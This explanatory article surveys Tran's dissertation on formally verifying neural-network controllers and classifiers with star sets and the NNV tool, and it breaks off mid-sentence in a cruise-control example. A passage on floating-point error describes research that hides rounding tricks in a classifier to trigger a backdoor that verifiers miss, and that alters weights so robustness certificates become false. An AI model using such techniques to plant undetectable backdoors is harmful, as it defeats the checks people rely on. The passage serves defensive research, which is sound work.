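# Hoang-Dung Tran's dissertation on verifying learning-enabled cyber-physical systems

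## The dissertation and the problem it addresses

A cyber-physical system is a physical machine run by software, such as a car with automatic braking or an unmanned submarine. It is learning-enabled if at least one part of the software, often the controller, was trained on data. Verifying such a system means proving mathematically that it stays within stated limits, which is a stronger guarantee than running it many times and finding no fault. Hoang-Dung Tran addresses this task in *Verification of Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a doctoral dissertation completed at Vanderbilt University in August 2020. Tran computes a set containing everything the system can do from a given range of starting points, then checks whether anything in the set violates the stated limits.

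Tran worked in VeriVITAL, a Vanderbilt laboratory led by Tran's adviser, Taylor T. Johnson. According to Vanderbilt University's *Tran receives IEEE cyber-physical systems dissertation award*, the dissertation won the 2021 Outstanding Ph.D. Dissertation Award from the IEEE Technical Committee on Cyber-Physical Systems. The award was for applying star sets, a compact way of representing large sets of points, to "the scalable verification of neural networks in cyber-physical systems". Scalable means that the computation remains practical as networks grow, which was not true of earlier exact methods.

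Tran explains in the abstract that engineers had begun to use deep neural networks in self-driving cars, underwater vehicles and medical image diagnosis because the networks outperform other techniques at complicated tasks. But people can die when a network fails in a safety-critical machine, and the networks' behaviour is generally unpredictable because they are highly nonlinear. A slight change to the input can change the output dramatically.

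A trained network is "unpredictable" in the sense that nobody can tell, just by inspecting its formula, how it will behave across a whole region of inputs, nearly all of which are untried. The formula is fixed, so anyone with a computer can calculate its output for a single input.

### Why testing falls short

The simplest network Tran treats is the feed-forward network, in which numbers pass through a series of layers without looping back. Each neuron in a layer multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function f to the total. The output of neuron i is therefore yᵢ = f(Σⱼ ωᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ). Training sets the weights and biases.

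The most important activation function here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron with weights 1 and −1 and no bias gives 2 for the inputs 3 and 1, and 0 for the inputs 1 and 3. Without the bend at zero, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum plus a constant, which would be easy to check. The bend makes the network piecewise linear, and the number of linear pieces can grow very fast. Tran, Xiang and Johnson point out in their 2020 survey, *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, that checking even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

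Testing does not get around the difficulty. Take a small network with one input x, anywhere from 0 to 1, and the output

1000 × [ReLU(x − 0.44) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.45) + ReLU(x − 0.46)].

An engineer who tests the network at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gets zero all eleven times. At x = 0.45, however, the output is 10. More tests would catch this spike, but three neurons are enough to build a narrower one that fits between the points of any finite set of tests.

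Tests can support a proof only when combined with another fact, such as a bound on how much the output can change between tested points. Tran and Xiang describe a simulation-based method that works this way. It covers the input set with small cells, bounds how much the output can vary within each cell, and takes the union of the results. Running more simulations makes the method more precise but requires more computation, and the method's error builds up as the network gets deeper.

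### The machine around the network

Engineers call the physical process being controlled the plant and describe it with equations of motion. In a neural network control system, the network takes in measurements of the plant and computes a command. The command changes the plant's motion, and new measurements go back to the network, forming a feedback loop.

Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, study a car that has to brake for a stationary vehicle. The plant is described by the distance to the obstacle and the car's speed, which the model updates every fifteenth of a second. At each step, the distance shrinks by the speed times the step length, and the speed changes by the acceleration times the step length. The acceleration depends on the network's braking command.

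The loop makes errors compound. Suppose an analyst computes a set of possible distances and speeds that is slightly too large. The set of possible braking commands will then be too large, and so will the next set of distances and speeds. After enough steps, the computed set may include collisions that the modelled car could never have.

The analyst has to prove two kinds of properties, safety and robustness. A safety property is a limit on the outputs or states. For a network on its own, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, write this limit as a set of linear inequalities on the outputs. For the braking car, the time left before a collision must be longer than full braking would take, at every step up to a fixed last one. A proof of safety therefore holds only for a stated length of time, a stated range of starting speeds and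 distances, and a mathematical model of the car.

A network is robust if no input change within a stated bound changes its answer. For an image classifier, this means the correct label must keep the highest score on every altered image the bound allows. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, use an attack that darkens bright pixels. In one version, every pixel with a brightness of at least 250 out of 255 may drop to any value between 0 and roughly 2.5. This affects about 15 pixels per image on average, but each can take any value in that range, so there are infinitely many possible altered images.

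### Reachable sets

Tran's answer is to push the entire set of inputs through the network at once. The reachable set is the set of all outputs or states a system can produce from a given set of inputs or starting states. For a feed-forward network with ReLU neurons, the analyst builds it layer by layer. If I is the input set, W₁ the first layer's weights and b₁ its biases, then the first layer's reachable set is

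R₁ = {ReLU(W₁x + b₁) : x ∈ I}.

R₁ is then the input set for the second layer, and the process repeats through the last layer. The network is safe if and only if the final set contains no point that violates the requirement. For the one-input network above, the reachable set is the interval from 0 to 10. The network is therefore safe if its output must never exceed 12, but unsafe if the limit is 5. The output exceeds 5 exactly when the input is between 0.445 and 0.455.

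Exact analysis computes the reachable set itself, which can take a great deal of computation. Over-approximate analysis computes a larger set that is certain to contain the reachable one. The crudest method tracks only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. In the example, the three neurons range from 0 to 0.56, 0 to 0.55 and 0 to 0.54. Treating them as though they could vary independently gives an output range of −1100 to 1100. This range contains the true interval, but it is too wide to prove that the output stays below 12. Much of the skill in this field goes into finding sets that are quick to compute and not much larger than the reachable set.

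A method is sound if every system it declares safe is safe. It is complete if it can also prove every safe system safe and every unsafe system unsafe. Exact analysis is sound and complete, while over-approximate analysis is only sound. If the larger set it computes stays within the limit, so does the exact set inside it. But if the larger set crosses the limit, the exact set may still not cross it.

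Exact analysis requires a lot of computation, but one reason to use it is that it is complete. In their paper on feed-forward networks, Tran and colleagues add that nobody can tell how loose an approximation is without the exact set for comparison. Looseness also accumulates over the layers, so a method that is already loose on a small network is likely to be far looser on a deep one.

### Four problems, and who worked on them

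In the abstract Tran lists four problems that the framework had handled successfully:

1. safety and robustness of deep feed-forward networks
2. safety of neural network control systems
3. robustness of convolutional networks that classify images
4. robustness of semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image

Much of this was joint work. Tran names no companion papers in the abstract, but matching by subject gives one for each problem.

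The paper on feed-forward networks, by Tran, Manzanas Lopez and five others, appeared at a formal-methods conference in October 2019. It sets out the star-set method on which the rest builds. The emergency-braking paper came out the same month and covers control systems. Its six authors also tried to find how fast the car could be going before the proof fails, which is harder than checking whether the car is safe from a given start. They started with a range of speeds they could prove safe, raised the top speed a little at a time, checking after each increase, and stopped when the result became uncertain.

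In the corresponding 2020 paper on image classifiers, Tran, Bak, Xiang and Johnson extended star sets to images and called the result ImageStars.

The paper that matches the dissertation's work on segmentation is *Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability*, which Tran, Pal and six colleagues presented in July 2021, eleven months after the dissertation. A segmentation network gives thousands of answers per image, so a single yes or no fits badly. They measured the percentage of output pixels they could prove robust, along with a robust version of intersection-over-union, the usual score for how well predicted regions overlap the true ones. They wrote that no one had yet considered robustness verification for segmentation, although Tran had listed it a year earlier among the problems his dissertation handled. Presumably they did not count the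 dissertation as prior work. It would be unsafe to credit the dissertation with everything in the 2021 paper.

Twelve people wrote these four papers between them. Tran is the first author of each, and only Tran and Johnson appear on all four.

Tran and Xiang divide research on verifying intelligent systems into work on the learned component alone and work on the whole system, including how the component interacts with the physical process. Three of the four problems in the dissertation fall into the first group, although its title refers to cyber-physical systems. Proving that a classifier keeps recognising a stop sign does not prove that the car will stop. Only the work on control systems covers the whole system, and in its braking example the controller being analysed receives a distance and a speed, while a separate perception component detects the obstacle.

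### How NNV reaches a verdict

Tran implemented the framework in NNV, the Neural Network Verification tool. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) describe the original version in *NNV*. They wrote it mainly in Matlab, partly because engineers who design cyber-physical systems already use Matlab and its companion Simulink. *NNV3* (2026) extends the tool to more kinds of network.

NNV has two modules, a computation engine and an analyser. The engine turns a configuration file into a network object and, if the user also supplies a description of a plant, combines the network and plant into a control system. Its reachability solver then computes the reachable set of the network or control system, and its evaluator runs ordinary simulations. The analyser can plot the reachable set, check it against the safety requirement, and search for a counterexample, which is a specific input or starting state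 that leads to a violation.

This arrangement suits control systems because a feedback loop alternates between network and plant. The solver computes the set of commands the network can issue, applies that set to the plant, and feeds the resulting set of states back to the network for the next step. For plants with nonlinear equations of motion, NNV uses an existing tool called CORA to compute the plant's set of states.

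The analyser returns a verdict of safe, unsafe or unknown. With an exact solver, the verdict is either safe or unsafe, and for an unsafe system the star-based solver can compute the complete set of inputs that cause the violation. Exact analysis requires piecewise linear activation functions, such as ReLU, and in a control system the plant must also be linear and discrete-time. Real vehicles seldom have linear dynamics, if only because air drag grows with the square of speed. For a nonlinear plant, the user must use over-approximate analysis, which may not give a definite answer.

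An over-approximate solver can establish that a system is safe. If the set it computes crosses the limit, the result is initially "uncertain", and NNV automatically simulates the system to look for a real violation. In a study of adaptive cruise control, Tran and colleagues had the tool draw 1,000 random inputs from the input set. If any simulated run breaks the limit, the verdict is "unsafe", and that run is the evidence. If none does, the verdict is "unknown", because only a computed set can establish safety.

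The random search's chance of finding a failure depends on what fraction of the input set fails. In the one-input example with a limit of 5, the failing inputs make up 1% of the range, and the chance that 1,000 random draws miss them all is about 4 in 100,000. If they made up only a hundred-thousandth of the range, the same number of draws would miss them all 99 times out of 100. The user would then see "unknown" for an unsafe network, the same result as for a safe network whose over-approximate set was too large.

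## Star sets: the method and what its proofs guarantee

An analyst who wants to push a whole set of inputs through a network must first write that set down in a form a computer can work with. Tran's choice is the star set, which consists of all points

x = c + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ, where Ca ≤ d.

The centre c and the basis vectors v₁ to vₘ are fixed. The numbers a₁ to aₘ, called predicate variables, may take any values that satisfy the linear constraints Ca ≤ d. For example, the square with corners at (±1, ±1) is the star set with centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the constraints that a₁ and a₂ each lie between −1 and 1.

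Star sets are older than Tran's work on neural networks. Masara (2023), in *Star Set Based Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, traces them to a 2017 paper by Bak and Duggirala on large linear systems. In a linear system, one can simulate the motion from the centre of a set and along each basis vector, then add the results in the right proportions to find the motion from any other point in the set. This doesn't work for a network with ReLU neurons, so Tran and colleagues added a way to handle the bend in the ReLU function. The abstract of Tran's dissertation, *Verification of Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, mentions only "novel geometrical set data structures", but Masara cites the dissertation together with the 2019 paper on feed-forward networks for the star-based method. The definitions and theorems below come from that paper and its companions.

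### Moving and cutting a set

A layer's weight matrix W and bias vector b turn a star set into another star set. The centre c becomes Wc + b, each basis vector v becomes Wv, and the constraints on the predicate variables stay the same.

The analyst also has to cut sets, keeping only the points that satisfy some linear inequality h·x ≤ g. Substituting the formula for x turns this into an inequality on the predicate variables:

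(h·v₁)a₁ + … + (h·vₘ)aₘ ≤ g − h·c.

The cut adds this one line to the list of constraints and leaves the centre and basis vectors alone.

A star set can represent any bounded convex polyhedron. The more obvious way to describe such a set is with linear inequalities on x itself, which also makes the set easy to cut but can make a layer's output hard to compute. If W has an inverse, the analyst can rewrite each inequality in terms of the layer's output. But a layer that turns 50 numbers into five has no inverse, and neither does a ReLU step that sets one coordinate to zero. The analyst then has to eliminate variables, which can multiply the number of inequalities, or find every corner of the polyhedron and move each one. Finding every corner is infeasible for a box of possible 784-pixel images, which has 1,568 faces but about 10²³⁶ corners.

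In the NNV paper, Tran and colleagues attribute the slowness of their earlier polyhedron method to applying linear maps to polyhedra and repeatedly converting between faces and corners. Masara notes that nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for applying a linear map to a polyhedron given by inequalities. The 2019 survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* also rates star sets as more efficient than polyhedra for this operation.

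A drawback of star sets is that they don't directly give the range of a coordinate. To find the largest value of xᵢ, or to check whether any points are left after a cut, NNV has to solve a linear program, which means maximising a linear expression subject to linear constraints. One linear program is quick to solve, but a large network may require millions.

### The ReLU step

The exact algorithm handles the neurons of a layer one at a time. For neuron i, it finds the lowest value l and the highest value u that xᵢ takes in the star set. If l is at least zero, ReLU changes nothing. If u is at most zero, ReLU sets xᵢ to zero everywhere, so the algorithm sets entry i of the centre and of every basis vector to zero. If l is negative and u is positive, the algorithm splits the star set in two at xᵢ = 0, leaves the positive part unchanged and sets xᵢ to zero in the negative part. Later steps treat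 the two resulting star sets independently, so different processor cores can work on them at the same time.

The same idea works for any activation function made of straight pieces. Masara applies it to several others, including leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

The over-approximate algorithm avoids the split. When the range straddles zero, it adds a new predicate variable y to stand for the neuron's output, with three constraints:

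y ≥ 0, y ≥ xᵢ, y ≤ u(xᵢ − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of output against input, these lines enclose a triangle. Its two lower sides are the ReLU function, so the true output is always within the triangle. The layer's reachable set remains a single star set, with one more variable and three more constraints for each neuron treated this way. DeepPoly, a rival method, also uses a triangle but keeps only one of the two lower constraints to save computation. DeepZ, another rival, uses a parallelogram, which includes even more outputs that the neuron can never produce.

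A network with two ReLU neurons is enough to show the difference. Let the inputs a₁ and a₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

y₁ = a₁ + a₂ + 0.5, y₂ = a₁ − a₂, z = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂).

The requirement is z ≤ 3. After the weights and bias, the star set has centre (0.5, 0) and basis vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Since y₁ ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and y₂ from −2 to 2, both neurons split the set, and exact analysis ends with four star sets:

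| Sign of y₁ | Sign of y₂ | z on this star set | Largest z |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2a₁ + 0.5 | 2.5 |
| positive | negative | a₁ + a₂ + 0.5 | 2.5 |
| negative | positive | a₁ − a₂ | 1.5 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

The largest possible output is 2.5, so the network is safe.

In the over-approximate analysis, the upper sides of the two triangles are 0.625y₁ + 0.9375 and 0.5y₂ + 1. Their sum is 1.125a₁ + 0.125a₂ + 2.25, which reaches 3.5 when both inputs are 1. The neurons' true outputs there are 2.5 and 0, but the second triangle allows 1 instead of 0. Because 3.5 is above the limit, the analysis is inconclusive, and NNV would return "unknown".

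Separate intervals give a looser bound of 2.5 + 2 = 4.5. This adds the two neurons' maximums, which can't occur together because y₁ peaks when a₂ is 1 and y₂ peaks when a₂ is −1.

### Soundness, completeness and cost

Tran and colleagues prove that the exact algorithm is sound and complete. The network is safe if and only if no star set in the final reachable set contains a point that violates the requirement.

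The same theorem gives the complete set of failing inputs. Exact ReLU steps add constraints on the predicate variables but never change which input those variables describe. The analyst can therefore combine the constraints of any unsafe part of an output set with the centre and basis vectors of the original input set to get exactly the inputs responsible. Suppose the limit in the example were 2. The first star set in the table exceeds it when a₁ is above 0.75, and the second when a₁ + a₂ is above 1.5. Together, those two parts of the input square are the complete set of failing inputs.

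The over-approximate algorithm is only sound, because its new variables can take values that no input produces.

Exact analysis is complete, but it may produce 2ᴺ star sets for a network with N neurons. If the input set has p constraints and m predicate variables and the requirement has s constraints, verification takes 2ᴺ feasibility checks in the worst case, each with N + p + s constraints and m variables. The over-approximate algorithm ends with one star set, which has at most m + N variables and p + 3N constraints.

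The number of star sets is usually far below the worst case. Tran and colleagues tested ACAS Xu, a family of networks that issue collision-avoidance advice for aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, so the bound is 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰ star sets. In one test the reachable set consisted of 421. Many neurons never change sign over the input set, so they don't split it. Geometry limits how many pieces the other neurons can create. For example, 50 flat cuts through a five-dimensional set make at most about 2.4 million pieces, far fewer than 2⁵⁰, which is about a quadrillion.

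That geometric limit rises steeply with the number of inputs, which is a problem for images. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026), which uses NNV, describes exact analysis as often infeasible for high-dimensional systems or very large networks.

### Star sets made of images

An ImageStar is a star set whose centre and basis vectors are images, with one or more colour channels. For example, one pixel of a grey 4 × 4 image may be allowed to change by up to 2 in either direction. The centre is then the original image, the only basis image is 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere, and the predicate variable α lies between −2 and 2.

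A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, then adds a bias. Because this operation is linear apart from the bias, Tran and colleagues get an exact result by running the ordinary convolution on the centre image and a convolution without bias on each basis image, leaving the constraints unchanged. The same method works for average pooling, which replaces each block of pixels with its mean, for fully connected layers, and for batch normalisation, which rescales each channel.

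Max pooling keeps only the largest pixel in each block, and which pixel that is can depend on α. In Tran and colleagues' example, a block contains the values 4 + α, 3, 2 and 0. The largest is 4 + α when α is above −1 and 3 when it is below, so exact analysis splits the ImageStar in two at α = −1. In the worst case, every pixel in a block is the largest for some values of the predicate variables. Pooling a one-channel 4 × 4 image in 2 × 2 blocks could then produce 4⁴ = 256 ImageStars, and the number grows exponentially with the size of the image.

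The over-approximate method instead introduces a new variable β for the block's maximum, with β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6. These bounds can be loose, since when α is −2 the true maximum is 3 but β can take any value from 3 to 6. ReLU layers work as they do for ordinary star sets, with each pixel value treated as a neuron.

Max pooling and ReLU layers both require the ranges of pixel values, and finding these ranges takes the most time. Tran and colleagues estimate that for a 224 × 224 image with 32 channels, solving the linear programs at a hundredth of a second each would take about ten hours. They therefore first compute rough ranges from the ranges of the predicate variables alone, which rules out most splits, and then solve linear programs only for the pixels still undecided. Even so, these layers took most of the time when they analysed VGG19, a large image classifier.

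### The feedback loop

In a control system, the analyst must combine the set of states with the set of commands the network computes from them. Suppose the state x lies between −1 and 1, the controller issues u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. The true next state is 0.5x, which lies between −0.5 and 0.5. An analyst who keeps only the separate ranges of x (−1 to 1) and u (−0.5 to 0.5) concludes that the next state lies between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, the true range has shrunk to about ±0.001, while the computed range has grown to about ±58.

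Star sets avoid this because the state and the command share predicate variables. With x = a and u = −0.5a, the next state is a − 0.5a = 0.5a. More generally, let the plant follow xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ, where A and B are fixed matrices. If the state set has centre c and basis matrix V, and one of the network's output star sets has centre c′ and basis matrix V′, the next state set has centre Ac + Bc′ and basis matrix AV + BV′. It keeps the constraints of the output set, which already include those on the state.

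Tran and colleagues needed this property for their braking car. The controller computes a braking force from distance and speed, and a second network computes the acceleration from that force and the speed. The second network's inputs are therefore not independent, because the force depends on the speed. Polyhedra and intervals don't preserve that dependence, and the resulting sets became too large to be useful after two time steps.

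Tran and colleagues prove by induction over the time steps that the exact scheme computes the exact reachable set when the plant is linear and discrete-time and the controller uses ReLU. The proof extends to other piecewise linear activation functions. Under this scheme, however, the number of star sets can grow at every step. Their less computationally demanding scheme still analyses the controller exactly, then encloses all the resulting states in one box before the next step. The box discards any relation between distance and speed, but the scheme keeps the relation between state and command within each step.

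For nonlinear plants, NNV uses a tool called CORA, which divides each control period into smaller steps and approximates the equations of motion in each step with linear ones, adding an allowance for the error. The result is sound but not exact. CORA represents sets as zonotopes, which are star sets whose predicate variables each range independently between −1 and 1, so NNV can feed the last zonotope of each period directly back to the network.

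The analyst can also lose exactness when checking the requirement. The braking requirement depends on the time to collision, which is a nonlinear function of distance, speed and acceleration. Tran and colleagues estimated this time from the separate ranges of those three quantities, so their check could return "uncertain" even when the reachable set was exact.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

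All of these proofs treat the network as a function on the real numbers. But a computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation, and it may do so both when it runs the network and when it runs the verifier. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that an attacker can use these rounding errors to find inputs that disprove a complete verifier's robustness claims. They concluded that a verifier has to model rounding accurately or conservatively.

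A more precise verifier does not solve the problem, because the network that runs in the car still rounds. Computed from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision, a common number format, and 1 in double precision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid sums like this in a classifier of handwritten digits and used the result to switch on a backdoor. One version was 98.11% accurate in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Every verifier they tested missed a backdoor of this kind, and every one also missed their hardest backdoor based on the order of addition.

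They did not test NNV, but the objection applies to the star-set theorems because those also describe the real-valued network. A 2025 paper that Tran's adviser, Johnson, co-wrote calls the problem the "implementation gap".

The gap matters more when someone has altered the network to exploit it. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a different kind of certifier, which bounds how fast a network's scores can change as the input changes. For three ordinarily trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for input changes of about two millionths or less. A search of the certified test images found none at the standard bounds of 0.141 to 0.3. Murray then altered the weights to magnify rounding errors. This barely affected accuracy, but it made between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates provably false.

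Szász and colleagues suggest two possible remedies, neither of them finished. One is to run the network on a system that always performs its operations in the same order, so that a verifier can follow the same order and rounding rules. The other is to use fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known bound. Murray proves a limit on how far rounding can move a network's outputs, then certifies an input only if its margin is large enough to allow for that movement. The proof assistant Rocq checked the theory, but the certifier program itself is unverified.

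The same remedy should work for star sets. If rounding can change an output by at most δ, the analyst can check the reachable set against a limit that is stricter by δ. In the two-neuron example, the largest output is 2.5 and the limit is 3, so the proof still holds for any rounding error of up to 0.5. NNV would also have to allow for rounding in its own linear programs. In a feedback loop, the analysis has to allow for rounding at every control step, because each rounded command changes the state from which the network computes the next command.

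## What the experiments on networks and control systems found

Between 2019 and 2021, Tran and colleagues tested the star-set methods on aircraft collision avoidance, image classifiers, segmentation networks and two car controllers. The abstract of *Verification of Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* contains no numerical results, so the numbers here come from the companion papers.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

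The designers of ACAS Xu worked out its advice to unmanned aircraft in advance, stored it in a 2 GB lookup table, and trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in 3 MB. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* points out that the compression is not exact, so someone has to check that the networks still give safe advice. Each network takes five inputs describing the two aircraft and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The aircraft follows the advisory with the lowest score.

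In the NNV paper, Tran and colleagues reported on two of the ten safety properties that researchers use for these networks. Both require that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when another aircraft is directly ahead. In property 3 the other aircraft is flying towards one's own, and in property 4 it is flying away, but more slowly than one's own.

Tran and colleagues compared the star methods with several other methods. Reluplex, which Tran and Xiang describe in their survey, extends the simplex algorithm for linear programming with steps that repair mismatched ReLU inputs and outputs. Marabou is its successor. ReluVal bounds a network's outputs with symbolic intervals, whose endpoints are formulas in the inputs instead of fixed numbers. Tran and colleagues wrote their own versions of DeepZ and DeepPoly inside NNV. The times below are totals for all 45 networks on four processor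 cores.

| Method | Property 3: seconds | Property 3: verdicts | Property 4: seconds | Property 4: verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact star | 1,371 | 42 safe, 3 unsafe | 470 | 42 safe, 3 unsafe |
| Reluplex | 28,454 | 42 safe, 3 unsafe | 11,880 | 42 safe, 3 unsafe |
| Marabou | 19,466 | 42 safe, 3 unsafe | 8,470 | 42 safe, 3 unsafe |
| Marabou, divide and conquer | 111,880 | 42 safe, 3 unsafe | 25,110 | 42 safe, 3 unsafe |
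| ReluVal | 416 | 42 safe, 3 unsafe | 27 | 42 safe, 3 unsafe |
| Over-approximate star | 52 | 29 safe, 16 undecided | 19 | 32 safe, 13 undecided |
| DeepZ, in NNV | 3 | 2 safe, 43 undecided | 5 | 1 safe, 44 undecided |
| DeepPoly, in NNV | 8 | 45 undecided | 7 | 45 undecided |

The exact star method was about 21 times faster than Reluplex on property 3 and 25 times faster on property 4. But ReluVal reached the same verdicts as the exact star method three times faster on property 3 and 17 times faster on property 4. When Tran and colleagues discuss the times, they compare ReluVal only with the over-approximate star method. That method was eight times faster than ReluVal on property 3, but it left 16 networks undecided, while ReluVal left none.

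The exact star method does more work than ReluVal because it computes the whole reachable set before checking it. The time this takes depends on how many pieces the set breaks into. In the network-by-network results in Tran and colleagues' preprint, one network produced 70,631 star sets on property 3 and took 399 seconds, while another produced 88 and took less than two seconds. Three networks accounted for more than half of the total time. ReluVal was slow on a somewhat different group of networks. It took 139 seconds on one that the exact star method finished in eight, but the exact star method was faster on only two of the 45 networks.

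The same three networks failed both properties, but the failures are less worrying because the properties as researchers first stated them in 2017 exclude those three. The published table's legend reverses the labels, defining "SAT" as safe and "UNSAT" as unsafe. In the text, Tran and colleagues count the UNSAT networks as proved safe, following the usual convention that UNSAT means no input satisfies the description of a violation.

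Three of the 16 networks that the over-approximate star method left undecided on property 3 were unsafe, so no sound method could have proved them safe. The other 13 were safe, but the computed set was too large to prove it. The same happened with ten safe networks on property 4.

The DeepPoly row is weak evidence against the method. In the preprint, Tran and colleagues wrote that DeepPoly proved 19 networks safe on property 3. Their summary table gave 10, but the network-by-network results support 19. The published version gives zero in both text and table. The preprint describes estimating each neuron's range by tracing back through earlier layers, while the published version describes using only the ranges of the predicate variables. This change probably explains the drop, so the zero reflects a version of DeepPoly that takes less computation.

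Star sets also handle properties 3 and 4 better than some other properties. Tran and colleagues omitted properties 1 and 2, partly because they took so long to run. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020), which Tran co-wrote, covers all four and reports that NNV's exact star method was efficient on properties 3 and 4 but did not finish on the other two. Property 1 allows a large range of inputs, which creates many linear pieces to compute. A separate implementation of star sets had similar trouble with property 2. In *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023), exact analysis timed out on three networks, and over-approximate analysis verified only some of them.

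### Image classifiers

An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, while a network that classifies even small images has hundreds. In the ImageStar paper, Tran and colleagues first trained three classifiers of handwritten digits, with accuracies of 98%, 99.7% and 99.9%. They took 100 images that the networks classified correctly, applied the darkening attack to the bright pixels, and counted how many images they could prove kept the correct label. The table shows the results for the harshest version, which darkens about 25 of an image's 784 pixels.

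| Network | DeepPoly, in NNV: images proved | ImageStar: images proved | DeepPoly: seconds | ImageStar: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 65 | 71 | 54 | 119 |
| Medium | 38 | 88 | 3,148 | 2,462 |
| Large | ran out of memory | 99 | – | 1,522 |

These results are for the over-approximate version of ImageStar. On the large network, ImageStar was almost 17 times faster on average than DeepPoly in the five settings where DeepPoly finished. DeepZ could not prove any image robust on any of the networks. Tran and colleagues had again re-implemented both of the other methods in NNV. The comparison of precision is informative, but the times depend partly on the quality of their re-implementations.

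The proofs also cover less than the word "robust" suggests. In the harshest version of the attack, a darkened pixel may take any value from 0 to about 3.8 out of 255. The input set therefore contains no half-darkened pixels, and it contains the original image only if no pixel was bright enough to attack.

The headline experiment used VGG16 and VGG19, two classifiers of everyday photographs with more than 100 million parameters each. Tran and colleagues took 20 pictures of bell peppers and used an existing attack, DeepFool, to find a small change to each picture that made the network misclassify it. They then examined the images

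original + (l + δ) × (attacked image − original),

where l is the fraction of the attack already applied, such as 0.97, and δ may vary between 0 and a stated maximum. They proved 17 of the 20 pictures robust for VGG16 at each attack level from 96% to 98%. For VGG19 they proved all 20 at 96% and 97%, and 19 at 98%. DeepPoly proved exactly the same numbers, usually in about the same time.

The maximum for δ was one or two ten-millionths, so each input set was a very short line segment between two almost identical images, with one predicate variable. Near a brightness of 100, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.0000076 apart. With δ limited to one ten-millionth, a pixel's permitted range is narrower than this gap unless the full attack changes the pixel by more than 76 brightness levels. For many pixels, then, both ends of the segment would round to the same single-precision value.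 The experiment showed that NNV could propagate a set through a very large network, but it did not show that VGG19 resists any attack of practical concern.

Tran and colleagues also compared exact and over-approximate analysis on a single image of a bell pepper. At 98% of the attack, exact analysis proved that VGG19 was not robust and produced an image that the network classified as a strawberry, while over-approximate analysis returned "unknown". Exact analysis took only slightly longer, 68 seconds against 64, but its running time was erratic. At 50% of the attack, doubling the maximum δ raised it from 234 seconds to 1,770.

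Tran and his co-authors wrote that the size of the input set mattered most, and they suspected that every method able to handle large networks at the time worked only for small input sets. Over-approximate analysis avoids the growing number of ImageStars but still needs a lot of memory, because each approximated neuron adds another basis image. They estimated that if 100 neurons in VGG19's first ReLU layer have input ranges that straddle zero, the set passed to the next layer takes up about 2.4 GB.

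### Segmentation networks

Segmentation networks have far more outputs to bound than classifiers do. VeriVITAL's *Semantic Segmentation*, a tutorial for NNV, gives the example of a 128 × 128 image with 11 possible labels, for which the network computes 180,224 scores.

Tran and colleagues introduced relaxed reachability in their 2021 paper to reduce computation. The user chooses what percentage of the range-tightening linear programs to solve, and NNV keeps the rough range for the remaining neurons. The result is still sound because the rough range always contains the true one, but the triangle around the ReLU function gets bigger. For example, suppose a neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, but the rough range is −3 to 3. At an input of 0, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows outputs up to 0.5 with the tight range and up to 1.5 with the rough range.

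One of the two main scores, the percentage of pixels proved robust, can make a network look better than it is when most of the image is background, since the background may be easy to prove robust while the objects are not. The other is based on intersection-over-union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their union. If a digit covers 100 pixels, and the network labels 100 pixels as that digit but gets 80 of them right, the overlap is 80 pixels and the union is 120, for a score of 0.67. The robust version measures how much overlap the analyst can still guarantee under attack.

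The experiments included M2NIST, a set of images that each contain several handwritten digits. Segmentation networks first shrink an image and then enlarge it again, and Tran and colleagues found that their design mattered a great deal. Networks that shrank the image by average pooling, enlarged it by transposed convolution (a convolution that outputs a larger image) and had few ReLU layers were accurate, more robust and easier to verify. Relaxed reachability also cut verification time considerably for networks, including ordinary classifiers, whose ReLU layers took up most of that time.

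The ease of verification is unsurprising because transposed convolution, like average pooling, needs no splits or approximations. The robustness result is harder to interpret because an over-approximate method proves fewer pixels robust when its sets are looser, and extra ReLU layers loosen them. A network with many such layers can therefore get a low score even if no attack on it would succeed.

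### Adaptive cruise control

In the control experiments, the requirement is on the machine instead of the network. In the NNV paper, Tran and colleagues studied a car that follows another in the same lane. A ReLU network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the following car's acceleration every tenth of a second. The lead driver suddenly brakes, with a commanded acceleration of −5 m/s². For the next five seconds, or 50 control steps, the following car has to keep a distance in metres of at least

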